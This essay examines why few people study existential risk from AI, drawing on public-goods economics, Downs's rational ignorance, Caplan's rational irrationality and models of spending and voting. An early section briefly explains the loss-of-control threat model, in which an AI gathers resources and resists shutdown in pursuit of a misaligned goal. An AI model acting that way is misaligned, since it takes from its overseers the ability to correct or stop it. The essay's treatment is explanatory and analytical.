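# Why few people study existential risk, and what this does to public attention to AI

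## Safety as a public good, and what it takes to learn about a risk to everyone

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. One example is an asteroid large enough to wipe out the species. A small academic field studies such risks, and many people in it now count advanced artificial intelligence among the most serious. If they are right, every living person has a stake in the matter. Yet most people have never read the main arguments for and against this view, though a weekend is long enough to do so.

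Many of them are well placed to do so. The mathematician Timothy Gowers knew that a lot of very intelligent people feared extinction from AI, but he had thought about it much less than about climate change. He looked harder after Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and invited him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

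### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal, while a worldwide recession is global but "endurable", because people recover from it. An existential risk is global and "terminal", meaning it would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but can never achieve most of what they could have.

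A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity would recover. Researchers set very different thresholds for that harm. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), counts an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), a study of 272 experts, defines a catastrophic outcome as one that causes more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Covid-19, with over seven million recorded deaths, meets the second definition but reaches only about a hundredth of the first threshold. Two estimates of the risk of "catastrophe" may therefore refer to quite different events, and neither is an estimate of the risk of extinction.

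Experts who worry about AI generally have two dangers in mind, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). People might use very capable systems as weapons, for instance to make biological agents, or they might lose control of the systems themselves. Loss of control doesn't require malice in the machine, because gathering resources and resisting shutdown will usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. If the goal differs from what its makers wanted and the system is capable enough, they may notice too late to correct it. In 2002, Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

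These worries have become more mainstream in the field. AI experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, the safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Two months later, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

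The usual source for a numerical estimate of the risk from AI is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers with publications at leading AI venues. The 2023 survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, but answers varied widely. For one wording with a median of 5 percent, the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture by the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh (Australian Treasury, May 2026), reports that between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10 percent.

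Katja Grace, who led the survey, describes its methods in an *FAQ* (2025). About 15 percent of the researchers she contacted took part, and the invitation did not mention risk. Only 10.3 percent of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. Those who had thought little or very little about it had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. This is evidence against the suspicion that alarmed researchers pulled the figure up. It also means that for many respondents the 5 percent was a quick guess, and that many people who build AI have not given the risk much thought either.

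In newer figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, dated May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 percent chance if progress is rapid. The institute uses its own definition of catastrophe.

### Why people can all want safety and still not pay for it

Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. A lamp on a private lane is an example. Suppose the lamp costs 600 dollars and its light is worth 100 dollars to each of the twenty households on the lane. The light is worth 2,000 dollars to them together, but a household that buys the lamp alone pays 600 dollars for a benefit worth 100. Each household does best if its neighbors pay and it enjoys the light for free, which economists call free riding. If every household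 waits for the others to pay, the lane stays dark, even though they all want the light and know what it is worth to them.

Twenty households can hold a meeting and pay 30 dollars each, but eight billion people have no such meeting. In a short passage on what sets existential risks apart, Bostrom wrote in 2002 that reductions in these risks are "global public goods", so the market may supply too little of them and countries may have to act together.

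US agencies value an average American life at roughly 10 million dollars when they write safety rules. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from this figure, which makes avoiding a 1 percent risk of death worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones then models a society that cares only about people already alive. In most of the cases he tries, this society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to lower it.

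The arithmetic is different for one person deciding alone. Suppose, for illustration, that one American's efforts lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, that reduction is worth one cent to that person. It is worth 3.4 million dollars to some 340 million Americans together, and the rest of the world gains as well. The cent is the private return on the effort, and the total for everyone is the social return. The private return is tiny, even though the person's own life is at stake, because one person can change the risk so little. Gowers reasons from the social return when he says that mathematicians who cut the risk by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation. How strong a reason this gives someone to act depends on how much they care about strangers.

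### Leigh on markets, governments and attention

Leigh applies the same reasoning to firms and states. He uses *M* for the effort spent on reducing the risk and expresses the problem as *MSB*(*M*) > *MPB*(*M*), meaning that a little more effort benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes it. He then looks for the causes of this difference.

The people with the most to lose from extinction are not yet alive, so they cannot vote, sue or buy insurance. Countries free-ride on one another because safer laboratories or stricter controls on AI in one country protect all the rest. Companies profit from adding to the stock of dangerous capability, which Leigh calls *A*, but much of the gain from adding to the stock of defenses, *D*, goes to their rivals and to later generations. Leigh therefore expects *A* to outgrow *D*. Politicians also get little credit for a disaster that never happens.

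Leigh also blames uncertainty. Insurers can price house fires because they have long records of them, but nobody has a record of extinctions, so official estimates may be too low. This seems the weakest of his explanations, since a thin record can just as easily produce estimates that are too high. His partial reply is that underestimating the risk leaves no chance to learn from the mistake.

In Jones's model, a society that ignores future generations still wants to spend heavily on reducing existential risk, and Jones concludes that people today are very likely spending too little even from a selfish point of view. Indifference to future generations may worsen this neglect, but free riding among people alive today could be enough to cause it.

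Later in the lecture, Leigh extends the public-good argument from reducing a risk to learning about it. For an individual voter, he says, "the private return to learning deeply about existential risk is tiny", because one person has so little influence over global problems. Economists call staying uninformed for this kind of reason rational ignorance.

Knowledge is only partly a public good. Once a researcher publishes a sound estimate of the danger from AI, anyone can read it without leaving less for others, so everyone can benefit from the researcher's work. But each reader has to spend hours understanding the estimate, and nobody else can do this for them. The benefits of that effort, such as a better-informed vote, again go mostly to other people. The private return is therefore lower than the social return both for studying the risk and for reading the study. Salaries, reputation and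 curiosity partly close this gap, more for professional researchers than for readers.

This holds even if the danger is not real. If a society establishes that the risk from AI is negligible, it can stop worrying and spend its money elsewhere, and everyone shares that benefit too.

The history of the field is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. Beard and Torres trace thoughts about natural causes of human extinction back to the late nineteenth century, but they date the academic field to the last two decades. In 2002, Bostrom remarked on how little systematic work existed. He suggested that the technologies were too new, that the subject was speculative and spanned too many disciplines, and that people dislike thinking about something so depressing. He did not attribute the lack of work to the public-good problem he had just described, and any of the reasons he gave could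 limit research as much as free riding would.

### From one person's learning to a change in policy

Discussions of public attention to AI often treat four things as one: believing that AI is a serious risk, understanding the risk, thinking about it often, and voting on it. Someone may tell a pollster that AI could end humanity but be unable to say how, not think about it again for a month, and then vote based on the price of housing.

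| Term | Meaning | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Saying, when asked, that something is worrying | "How worried are you about AI?" |
| Knowledge | Grasping the main arguments and evidence, on both sides | Questions with right and wrong answers, or a request for reasons |
| Salience | How readily an issue comes to mind without prompting | "What is the most important problem facing the country?", with no list of answers |
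| Priority | The weight an issue carries against others when people vote or governments act | Choices between candidates or budgets that force a trade-off |

A poll that measures only concern cannot show whether people have looked into a risk or would give up anything to reduce it, since people can be highly concerned and still score low on both.

Several things have to happen before one voter's learning affects policy. A nurse who hears a radio item about AI and extinction has to suspect that the subject is worth looking up, and many listeners will not. She then needs time, and sources she can follow and has grounds to trust. She may reasonably decide that the danger is slight, and the process stops there. If she is worried instead, the worry has to last through weeks of shifts and bills. On election day it has to matter more to her than wages and health care, and one of the candidates has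 to offer something different on AI. Enough other voters have to do the same for politicians to notice. The politicians then have to pass a law, and the law has to work, which depends partly on what other countries do.

Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each of seven steps succeeded half the time, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. This is part of why the private return to learning is so low. It also means that a campaign that fixes one step, such as informing people, may change very little if a later step still fails.

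People can act on a risk without waiting for an election, as Tsimerman did when he changed his own work. Governments can also act by decree. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of the AI company Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A few well-placed people who learn about a risk can therefore matter more than millions of voters who don't, but if the public isn't pressing officials to act, they can also stop.

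Explanations of why so few people look into the risk differ mainly over where the process fails. One is that people gain too little from learning about the risk to justify the time. Another is that people hold whichever opinion about AI comforts them or suits their political side, because being wrong has no consequences for them. Many psychologists would point to how people think about dangers that have never happened before. People may also judge how serious a threat is by watching one another, and take the general calm as evidence that there is little to fear. Some critics deny that the process has failed, because they think the public already gives extinction from AI about as much attention as it deserves, or more.

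## The view that learning does not pay the learner

Leigh's remark that voters gain almost nothing by learning about existential risk comes from an older argument about politics in general. The American economist Anthony Downs made it in 1957, in a journal article and in the book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*. Downs concluded that voters can know little about politics without being lazy or foolish, because the benefit to them of knowing more would not justify the effort.

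### Downs's argument

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, starts from a rule that economists apply to any purchase, which is to buy a little more only if the extra amount brings in more than it costs. To get information, people mostly give up time, since even a free newspaper takes time to read. They benefit when the information helps them make a better decision.

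Suppose one party's policies would leave a shopkeeper $5,000 better off than the other's. The shopkeeper's vote changes who wins only if it decides the election, so the gain from voting correctly is $5,000 multiplied by the chance of casting the deciding vote. Downs thinks this chance is usually so small that "even a trivial cost" of getting information exceeds the return, however much the voter stands to lose if the wrong party wins.

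Voters still know something, because every society has a stream of what Downs calls "free" information. People get it from things they would do anyway, such as hearing the radio on the way to work, chatting with friends and reading the paper at the barber's. If the argument is right, most people will learn only what reaches them this way. They may hear many times that AI could be dangerous without ever spending an hour on the reasons. What they hear may also be one-sided, since Downs expects people who inform undecided voters to pick facts that help their own cause.

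Downs gives four reasons why a rational person might study politics anyway. They might enjoy it, expect a very close election, want to sway other voters, or want to lobby the government. Lobbying takes expert knowledge, but because few people have that knowledge, each of them has a real chance of influencing policy. People who earn their living in the industry concerned are the most likely to acquire this knowledge. Downs uses this to explain why tariffs favor producers over the far more numerous consumers.

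If most voters understood which policies served them, governments would have to adopt those policies, and people who had learned nothing would benefit too. Each voter is therefore better off leaving the studying to others. In a passage from his book reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2017), Downs describes the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes" and concludes that the election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed".

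For the electorate, becoming informed is "collectively rational, but individually irrational". Taxes usually solve problems of this kind. A town council, for example, could tax the twenty households on the dark lane to buy the lamp. Downs sees no such remedy for political ignorance, because governments cannot easily measure how well informed someone is, nobody agrees on how much each citizen should know, and forcing adults to study would probably do more harm than good. At most, democracies have made schoolchildren take civics.

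Voter turnout counts against this argument. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* uses the same reasoning to explain why people don't vote, yet many millions do. Some of them presumably vote out of a sense of duty, which might also lead people to study. Downs's defenders can answer that voting takes an hour or so, and that a sense of duty strong enough to get someone to the polling station may not get them through twenty hours of reading.

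Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, counts curiosity and duty among the benefits of being informed. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, since a defender can attribute any amount of learning to these motives. Gibbons also discusses critics who believe that most people never weigh the costs and benefits because they don't realize there is anything to find out, which the critics call radical ignorance.

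### The condition for one learner

An economics textbook from Macmillan points out that studying politics can fail to pay even when it changes a person's vote, because the vote will rarely change the result. It helps to keep these two steps apart when writing the argument as a condition. Let *p* be the chance that learning changes what a person does, and let *e* be the amount by which the new action lowers the probability of a disaster. *V* is what avoiding the disaster is worth to that person. *U* is any private use or pleasure they get from the knowledge, and *C* is the cost of acquiring it. A self-interested person learns only if

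*p* × *e* × *V* + *U* > *C*

These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. Learning the main arguments about AI and extinction takes twenty hours, and the learner values an hour at 30 dollars, so *C* is 600 dollars. If a million more citizens learned the arguments, the risk of extinction would fall by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. That is an average reduction of one in a billion per learner. The average includes people who learn and then do nothing, so it stands for *p* × *e*.

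With *V* at 10 million dollars, as before, the learner's private return is again one cent, which pays for a little over one second of attention at 30 dollars an hour. Learning costs 60,000 times that return. The social return, summed across 330 million Americans, is 3.3 million dollars.

The conclusion that learning does not pay the learner holds even if the assumptions are far off. If each learner had a thousand times more effect, the private return would still be only ten dollars. The conclusion that learning benefits the country is less certain. All Americans together would gain only 330 dollars if each learner had ten thousand times less effect, and the twenty hours would then be a waste even for the country as a whole.

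On this view, a person's selfish reason to study existential risk depends on how much they can change the danger, not on how large it is. Suppose someone who thought the chance of extinction was 5 percent comes to believe it is 50 percent. They have no more selfish reason to study the subject than before, unless they also think they can now do more about it. Frightening people about AI may therefore do little to make them read about it, if self-interest guides them.

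A selfish person could therefore realistically recover 600 dollars only through *U*. Curiosity or a salary makes the learning worthwhile for a few people, but most of what others could profitably learn about AI, such as how to use it at work, would teach them little about whether it could end humanity.

### The same sums for a whole society

The example above leaves out future generations, and so do two more careful estimates of what societies should spend.

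Jones begins with Covid-19, a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response, mainly by cutting back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones asks what a similar response would look like. In the model, a society spends part of its income on safety for ten years and then faces a single risk of extinction. With no spending, the risk is 1 percent. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent, and no amount of spending can lower it below 0.5 percent.

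On these assumptions, the society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones then runs the model 10 million times with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. If the society also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the best level under the original assumptions rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

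Jones finds that a society should spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1. The numbers are the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and what people would pay to remove all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The main weakness of the estimate is that nobody has good evidence on how effective such spending is.

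In Jones's model, society chooses as if it were one person, so free riding cannot occur. If people choose separately, one American's spending gives that American only one part in 330 million of the protection it would give if everyone matched it. In the same test, the 3 from the main case falls to about one hundred-millionth, and a selfish individual does best to spend nothing.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar result using the methods that US agencies use for road safety. They consider a ten-year program against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, including systems to detect new pathogens and AI safety research. They expect the program to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at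 least 0.1 percentage points.

Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, an American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that amount. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at 7 million dollars, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of 1.27 trillion dollars. Because the benefits come later than the costs, they discount this total by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves 646 billion dollars. About 510 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive.

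The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgment, which they defend as easy to achieve, and the program would still break even at about 0.06 points. Split equally, the program would cost each American about $1,210 and bring each a benefit worth about $1,960. But if only one American paid $1,210, that person would get back less than a thousandth of a cent.

People can therefore refuse to contribute to a program on their own and still sensibly vote for a tax that funds it. A reader made this point in the comments on *Disasters Are Worth Preventing*, an Overcoming Bias post about an older model of economic catastrophes. In that model, a permanent consumption tax of about 9 percent would be worth paying to halve a 2 percent yearly risk. Another reader found this absurd, and the reply was that voters are choosing whether to make everyone pay, including themselves.

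### Whether a greater danger makes people less patient

Learning about the risk could even weaken the incentive to prevent it. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who accept that extinction is possible will care less about the future, because they may not live to enjoy it.

In the model, everyone faces a chance *m* of dying in each period and a chance *M* that humanity goes extinct. Selfish people multiply the value of a pleasure one period away by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), the chance that they will still be alive to have it, so both dangers make them impatient in the same way. Parents who value their descendants' pleasures as much as their own multiply it by 1 − *M* alone, if births exactly replace deaths. Their children will enjoy what they themselves miss, so having children insures them against their own death, but not against extinction, which would kill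 the children too.

Prevention costs money now and brings benefits later, so impatient people should spend less on it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to avert it. They make an exception for measures that people believe will work, because people who adopt them can also lower their estimate of the risk.

This exception may cover most of the cases that matter. The equations describe how people value future consumption but include no decision about prevention, so they don't formally show that impatience leads to neglect. Jones's model includes that decision, and in it a higher risk justifies more spending: 8.3 percent of GDP when the risk is 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent when it is 1 percent and 23.2 percent when it is 2 percent. When the risk is higher, there is more to gain from reducing it, and in these cases that outweighs any loss of patience.

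The extra impatience is also modest. An added extinction risk of 1 percent a year reduces the value of a benefit thirty years away by about a quarter. According to research that Growiec and Prettner cite, adults in experiments already discount the future by about 33 percent a year on average, and one more point would make little difference to someone that impatient. The paradox is most convincing for people who think the danger is great and nothing can be done, because they have little practical reason to read more about it.

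### What altruism changes

The return is one cent only for a learner who cares about nobody else. If the learner gives each stranger's interests one-thousandth of the weight of their own, the 3.3 million dollars that Americans gain counts as 3,300 dollars to the learner, well above the 600-dollar cost of twenty hours of study. At a weight of one ten-thousandth, the gain counts as 330 dollars, which is less than the cost. The break-even weight is about 1 in 5,500.

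| Weight on each stranger | Return if only Americans count | Return if all eight billion people count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 1/100,000 | $33 | $800 |
| 1/10,000 | $330 | $8,000 |
| 1/1,000 | $3,300 | $80,000 |

The last column values every life in the world at the American figure of 10 million dollars.

These weights are easier to judge as sums of money. Someone who weights strangers at one-thousandth would pay up to $10,000 to save a stranger's life, and someone at the break-even weight would pay about $1,800. Many people would surely pay that much to save a child drowning in front of them, but fewer would pay it for someone they will never meet. If foreigners count too, a weight of 1 in 100,000 is enough to break even, which is equivalent to paying $100 to save a life.

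If the assumptions are roughly right, selfishness alone is a poor explanation of why so few people study the risk, because even mild concern for others should lead many of them to study it. But altruists could instead work the twenty hours and give the 600 dollars they earn to a charity, which would be the better choice if the charity did more good than their study would. They may also doubt that their learning would lower the risk by anything close to one in a billion. Research on voting gives some idea of whether that doubt is justified.

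### From casting a vote to studying for it

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that voting can be rational for people who care about others, even though a single vote almost never changes the result. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to be decisive, but the result also affects more people. These two effects can roughly cancel out.

Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, gives a short proof of this idea. Let *N* be the number of citizens, *b* the average benefit to each of them if the better candidate wins, *d* the chance that one vote is decisive and *c* the cost of voting. A decisive vote makes or breaks a tie, and a coin toss settles ties, so a decisive vote is worth half the difference between the candidates. The expected benefit of a vote to the public is therefore ½ × *b* × *N* × *d*. If *d* is at least 1/*N*, this is at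 least half of *b*, so a voter who gives everyone's interests equal weight should vote whenever *b* is more than twice *c*.

Barnett thinks both conditions often hold. The US government collects about 10,000 dollars per citizen in taxes each year. If one candidate would spend that money 5 percent more efficiently, *b* is 500 dollars. A vote is then worth at least 250 dollars to the public, far more than most people lose by going to the polls.

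The condition on *d* is the controversial one. *Casting the Decisive Vote* compares two simple models of it. In one, the chance of deciding an election is about one in the square root of the number of voters, or about one in 11,000 for 122 million voters. The other, from the philosopher Jason Brennan, gives a chance of about one in 10 to the power of 2,659 for a US presidential election.

Brennan's tiny figure comes from treating each of 122 million voters as a separate coin with a known bias of 50.5 percent towards one candidate. That candidate should win by about 1.2 million votes, give or take some 11,000, so a tie is all but impossible. In a real campaign, nobody knows the bias so exactly. A candidate who seems to be half a point ahead may be level, and this uncertainty makes a tie vastly more likely. Barnett derives a chance of at least 1/*N* from weak assumptions, provided each candidate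 has at least a 10 percent chance of winning. For a close national election, 80,000 Hours' *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* puts the odds between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million for voters in competitive districts.

The harder question for altruists is whether they know which candidate is better. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *It’s EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn’t EA* (2020) criticizes its supporters for guessing at the difference between candidates when they would demand careful research before a donation. Brennan and Christopher Freiman's *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism* develops the case against the altruistic argument for voting. According to Gibbons, it shows that the argument applies only to a small group of unusually well-informed people.

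In a passage in Econlib's *Freiman How Is Voting Like the SAT* (2019), Freiman compares voting to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The exam takes a few hours, but preparing for it takes years. Voting carefully also takes preparation, so the effort to weigh against its benefit is much more than an hour at the polls. One reader of the blog objected that voters, unlike exam candidates, are allowed a cheat sheet and so can share the work. Gibbons replies to such arguments that finding out which shortcuts to trust also takes a lot of work. This is a difficulty with AI, where researchers' own estimates of the risk vary widely.

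Barnett's formula can also be applied to study. If altruists who know nothing pick the better candidate half the time, and twenty hours of reading raises this to 60 percent, then the reading moves a vote from the worse candidate to the better one one time in ten. Moving a vote is worth *b* × *N* × *d*, twice as much as adding one. With *b* at 500 dollars and *d* at 1/*N*, the reading is worth 50 dollars to the public and costs 600. In a competitive district where *d* is one in 10 million, it is worth 1,650 dollars. The case for voting therefore extends to study only in some places, even for people who care about every citizen as much as themselves.

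The stakes are higher when an election affects the risk of extinction. If one candidate would lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points more than the other, *b* is 10,000 dollars per American, and the reading is worth 1,000 dollars to the public even when *d* is only 1/*N*. A learner who weights strangers at one-thousandth would value that benefit at only one dollar, compared with 3,300 dollars in the earlier example at the same weight.

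The two results differ because the earlier example assumed that each learner lowers the risk by one in a billion. An ordinary voter who takes no other action lowers it by about three in ten trillion. A voter in a competitive district lowers it by 33 to 330 times as much, which is still well below one in a billion. The earlier assumption makes sense only if informed people do more than vote.

Some altruists who study existential risk go on to persuade friends, write to their representatives or change careers. Their votes can also matter even when they don't decide an election, if parties choose their policies to win votes, as Downs assumes. A party that sees a million people ready to vote on AI may adopt their demands before the election, and its rival may do the same. How much good altruists should expect from twenty hours of study depends largely on how readily politicians respond in this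 way. If politicians respond very little, most altruists are right to spend their time on something else.

### When one more informed person changes nothing

Politicians may also ignore a group until it becomes large. Downs notes that one person cannot bring about better policies by learning when nobody else is well informed. If politicians respond only once a million people have learned, dividing the total effect by a million is a misleading measure of what each person achieves, because policy doesn't change until the last of them learns.

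For people who don't know how many others will learn, this changes less than it seems to. Suppose the government acts as soon as a million people are informed, and that its action cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks any number of other learners from zero to 2 million is equally likely has a one in 2 million chance of being the person who brings the total to a million. On average, they lower the risk by one in 2 billion, half as much as in the original example. Altruists who weight strangers at one-thousandth would value this at 1,650 dollars and should still study.

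Being the millionth learner is worth 10,000 dollars to a selfish person, who would therefore need a 6 percent chance of being the millionth to justify spending 600 dollars. Even if they knew that the number of other learners was within 10,000 of the threshold, their chance would be only about one in 20,000, and their expected return would be about 50 cents.

A threshold discourages study most when people expect few others to study. Someone who is confident that only ten thousand people will ever study the risk sees practically no chance of being the millionth, so even an altruist would expect studying to do almost no good. If everyone thinks this way, they all stay ignorant and their low expectations prove correct. The same people might all study if each expected about a million others to do so.

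## The view that opinions about AI risk cost nothing to hold

Rational ignorance explains why people know little about politics, but not why many of them have firm opinions anyway. The economist Bryan Caplan tries to explain those opinions in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*. He starts from the observation that some beliefs are more pleasant to hold than others, because they comfort or flatter the believer. He argues that people think carefully when they would lose a lot by acting on a false belief, but believe what they enjoy believing when they would lose almost nothing, which he calls rational irrationality.

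### What a mistake costs a shopper and a voter

A shopper who thinks oranges cost a dollar when they cost 50 cents will buy too few. The shopper bears the loss, and so has a good reason to check the price tag. When a voter backs a policy that would leave them $10,000 worse off, the mistake costs them money only if their vote is decisive, as with the shopkeeper in Downs's argument. If the odds of casting the decisive vote are one in 10 million, the mistake costs the voter a tenth of a cent on average.

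When a mistaken belief does its holder almost no harm, even a little pleasure is reason enough to hold it. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Caplan imagines a tariff that makes every voter $1,000 poorer, while each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that tariffs help. A voter gains from the belief as long as their chance of deciding the election is below 1 percent, because the expected loss is then less than $10. If everyone holds the belief, the tariff passes and they each end up $990 worse off.

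Caplan thinks people leave a pleasant belief unexamined until being wrong could hurt them, rather than discovering the truth and then rejecting it. His students get angry when he tells them that pushing up wages causes unemployment, yet none of them asks for a million dollars a year when applying for a job. Stalin let a quack, Trofim Lysenko, take over Soviet biology, which damaged farming, but he protected physicists from similar interference because he wanted an atomic bomb.

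Experiments give the theory less support than these stories do. A review of 74 experiments by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth found that paying participants for good performance most often made no difference to the average result. Caplan replies that experiments last a few hours, while people take months or years to learn to think better about a subject. Most experiments also avoid religion and politics, where people have a motive to get the answer wrong. His reply is fair, but the evidence for the theory still consists mainly of everyday examples.

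### Ignorance with and without confidence

Rational ignorance and rational irrationality both predict that voters will know little. Rational ignorance also implies that people who haven't learned about a subject should be unsure about it and quick to change their minds. Caplan (2001), in *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, argues that people instead hold political and religious beliefs with great certainty despite having little information, and that their errors lean in one direction.

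The direction of voters' errors matters because random errors cancel out. If 90 percent of voters choose by tossing a coin, they split evenly, and the informed 10 percent decide the election. But if the 90 percent share a false belief that they enjoy holding, they outvote the informed 10 percent.

When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", only 13 percent gave no opinion, although few of the respondents can have studied the question. About 36 percent chose an extreme answer, either "very" or "not at all" concerned. These results seem to fit Caplan's prediction better than Downs's, but they are weak evidence, because people can report a feeling without being sure of any fact. To test the predictions, pollsters would also have to ask how certain people are and what would change their minds.

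Some critics think ignorance alone can explain voters' errors. Cato Unbound's *The Answer May Be Libertarianism* (2006) argues that Caplan's own data on the public's mistakes about economics show ignorance, and that he has given no reason to think elites are free of it. This is close to the idea of radical ignorance, in which people may be confident in a view because they don't know that a good argument against it exists. Caplan's best evidence against this is that people often resent correction, when someone who was merely ignorant should welcome it.

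A more philosophical objection is that nobody can rationally decide to believe a policy is good because the belief is pleasant. Believing that a policy is best already means being committed to it, so a person who noticed that they believed it for pleasure would have to give up the belief. This is a reason not to call the behavior rational, but a much weaker reason to doubt that people behave this way, since they can avoid noticing why they hold the belief.

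### Voting as cheering

Caplan built on an earlier theory of expressive voting by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. Football fans cheer to show whose side they are on, not because they expect the noise to win the game, and Brennan and Lomasky think many people vote for the same reason. An expressive voter may support a tariff out of patriotism while knowing it will make the country poorer, whereas Caplan's rationally irrational voter sincerely believes it will make the country richer.

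The same difference could arise with AI. Two people might both tell a pollster that the danger is nonsense because their political side says so, even though one of them worries about it in private. That person might act on the worry if something important depended on it.

Robbett and Matthews (2018), in *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, compared Americans who answered factual questions by group vote with others whose own answer was decisive. The voters gave more partisan answers. Free information narrowed the gap between the parties, but when information cost something, voters generally did without it, as Downs would expect. Robbett and Matthews suggested in Nieman Lab (2020) that Covid-19 might be an exception, with partisans answering as they really believed. If so, a danger to people's own health may make them less likely to answer just to support their party, but still leave the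 two parties sincerely divided.

Researchers disagree about how often people answer ordinary polls insincerely to support their party. Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* describes an influential view that many partisan answers are insincere, which some take as good news because people can still act on what they really believe. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* reports four experiments in the United States and Israel that found some insincerity, though other studies have found none. Paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias in quizzes about the economy, but a researcher named Graham, who surveyed over 2,800 Americans in 2025, told PsyPost that the reason is unclear. Without payment, people may be lying, or they may be reasoning badly and believing the answer they reach.

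### What it costs different people to be wrong about AI

Caplan's reasoning applies to AI with little change, because most people can do almost nothing about the danger. The following figures show how the cost of a mistake rises with a person's influence. The person's own life is again valued at 10 million dollars, and the changes in risk are invented for illustration.

| Who is mistaken | How much their choices change the risk of extinction | Average cost to them | Average deaths worldwide |
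|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen | 1 in a billion | 1 cent | 8 |
| An employee of an AI laboratory | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | 80,000 |
| The head of a laboratory or government | 1 in 100 | $100,000 | 80 million |

For a citizen with no connection to AI, the social effects of an opinion easily outweigh one cent. Talking about extinction at dinner may make someone look clever to some friends and unhinged to others. Caplan notes that a castaway can safely believe anything about history until a second castaway arrives. Even then, the danger is in disagreeing with the other person, whichever of them is right. Many people will find it easiest to have no view on AI at all, and for them this theory makes the same prediction as rational ignorance.

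Other people have political reasons to reject the risk, and with so little at stake in holding an opinion, a weak reason is enough. A believer in free markets may dislike that the argument usually leads to regulation. A critic of technology companies may hear talk of extinction as advertising for a powerful product. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observes that the subject returned to the news just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. He also argues that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard, and that more mundane harms are far likelier. These arguments still need an answer on their merits, even if people have political motives for liking them.

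Shareholders have money at stake, but it gives them little reason to be right about extinction. Someone with $50,000 in a chipmaker's shares can lose a lot by misjudging next year's sales. Selling the shares would barely change the risk of extinction, and if extinction happened, money held elsewhere would be worthless too. A careful investor may therefore study the company's accounts for hours and never look into whether its products are dangerous. The investor could also accept the danger and keep the shares, though believing that AI is safe would make owning them more comfortable.

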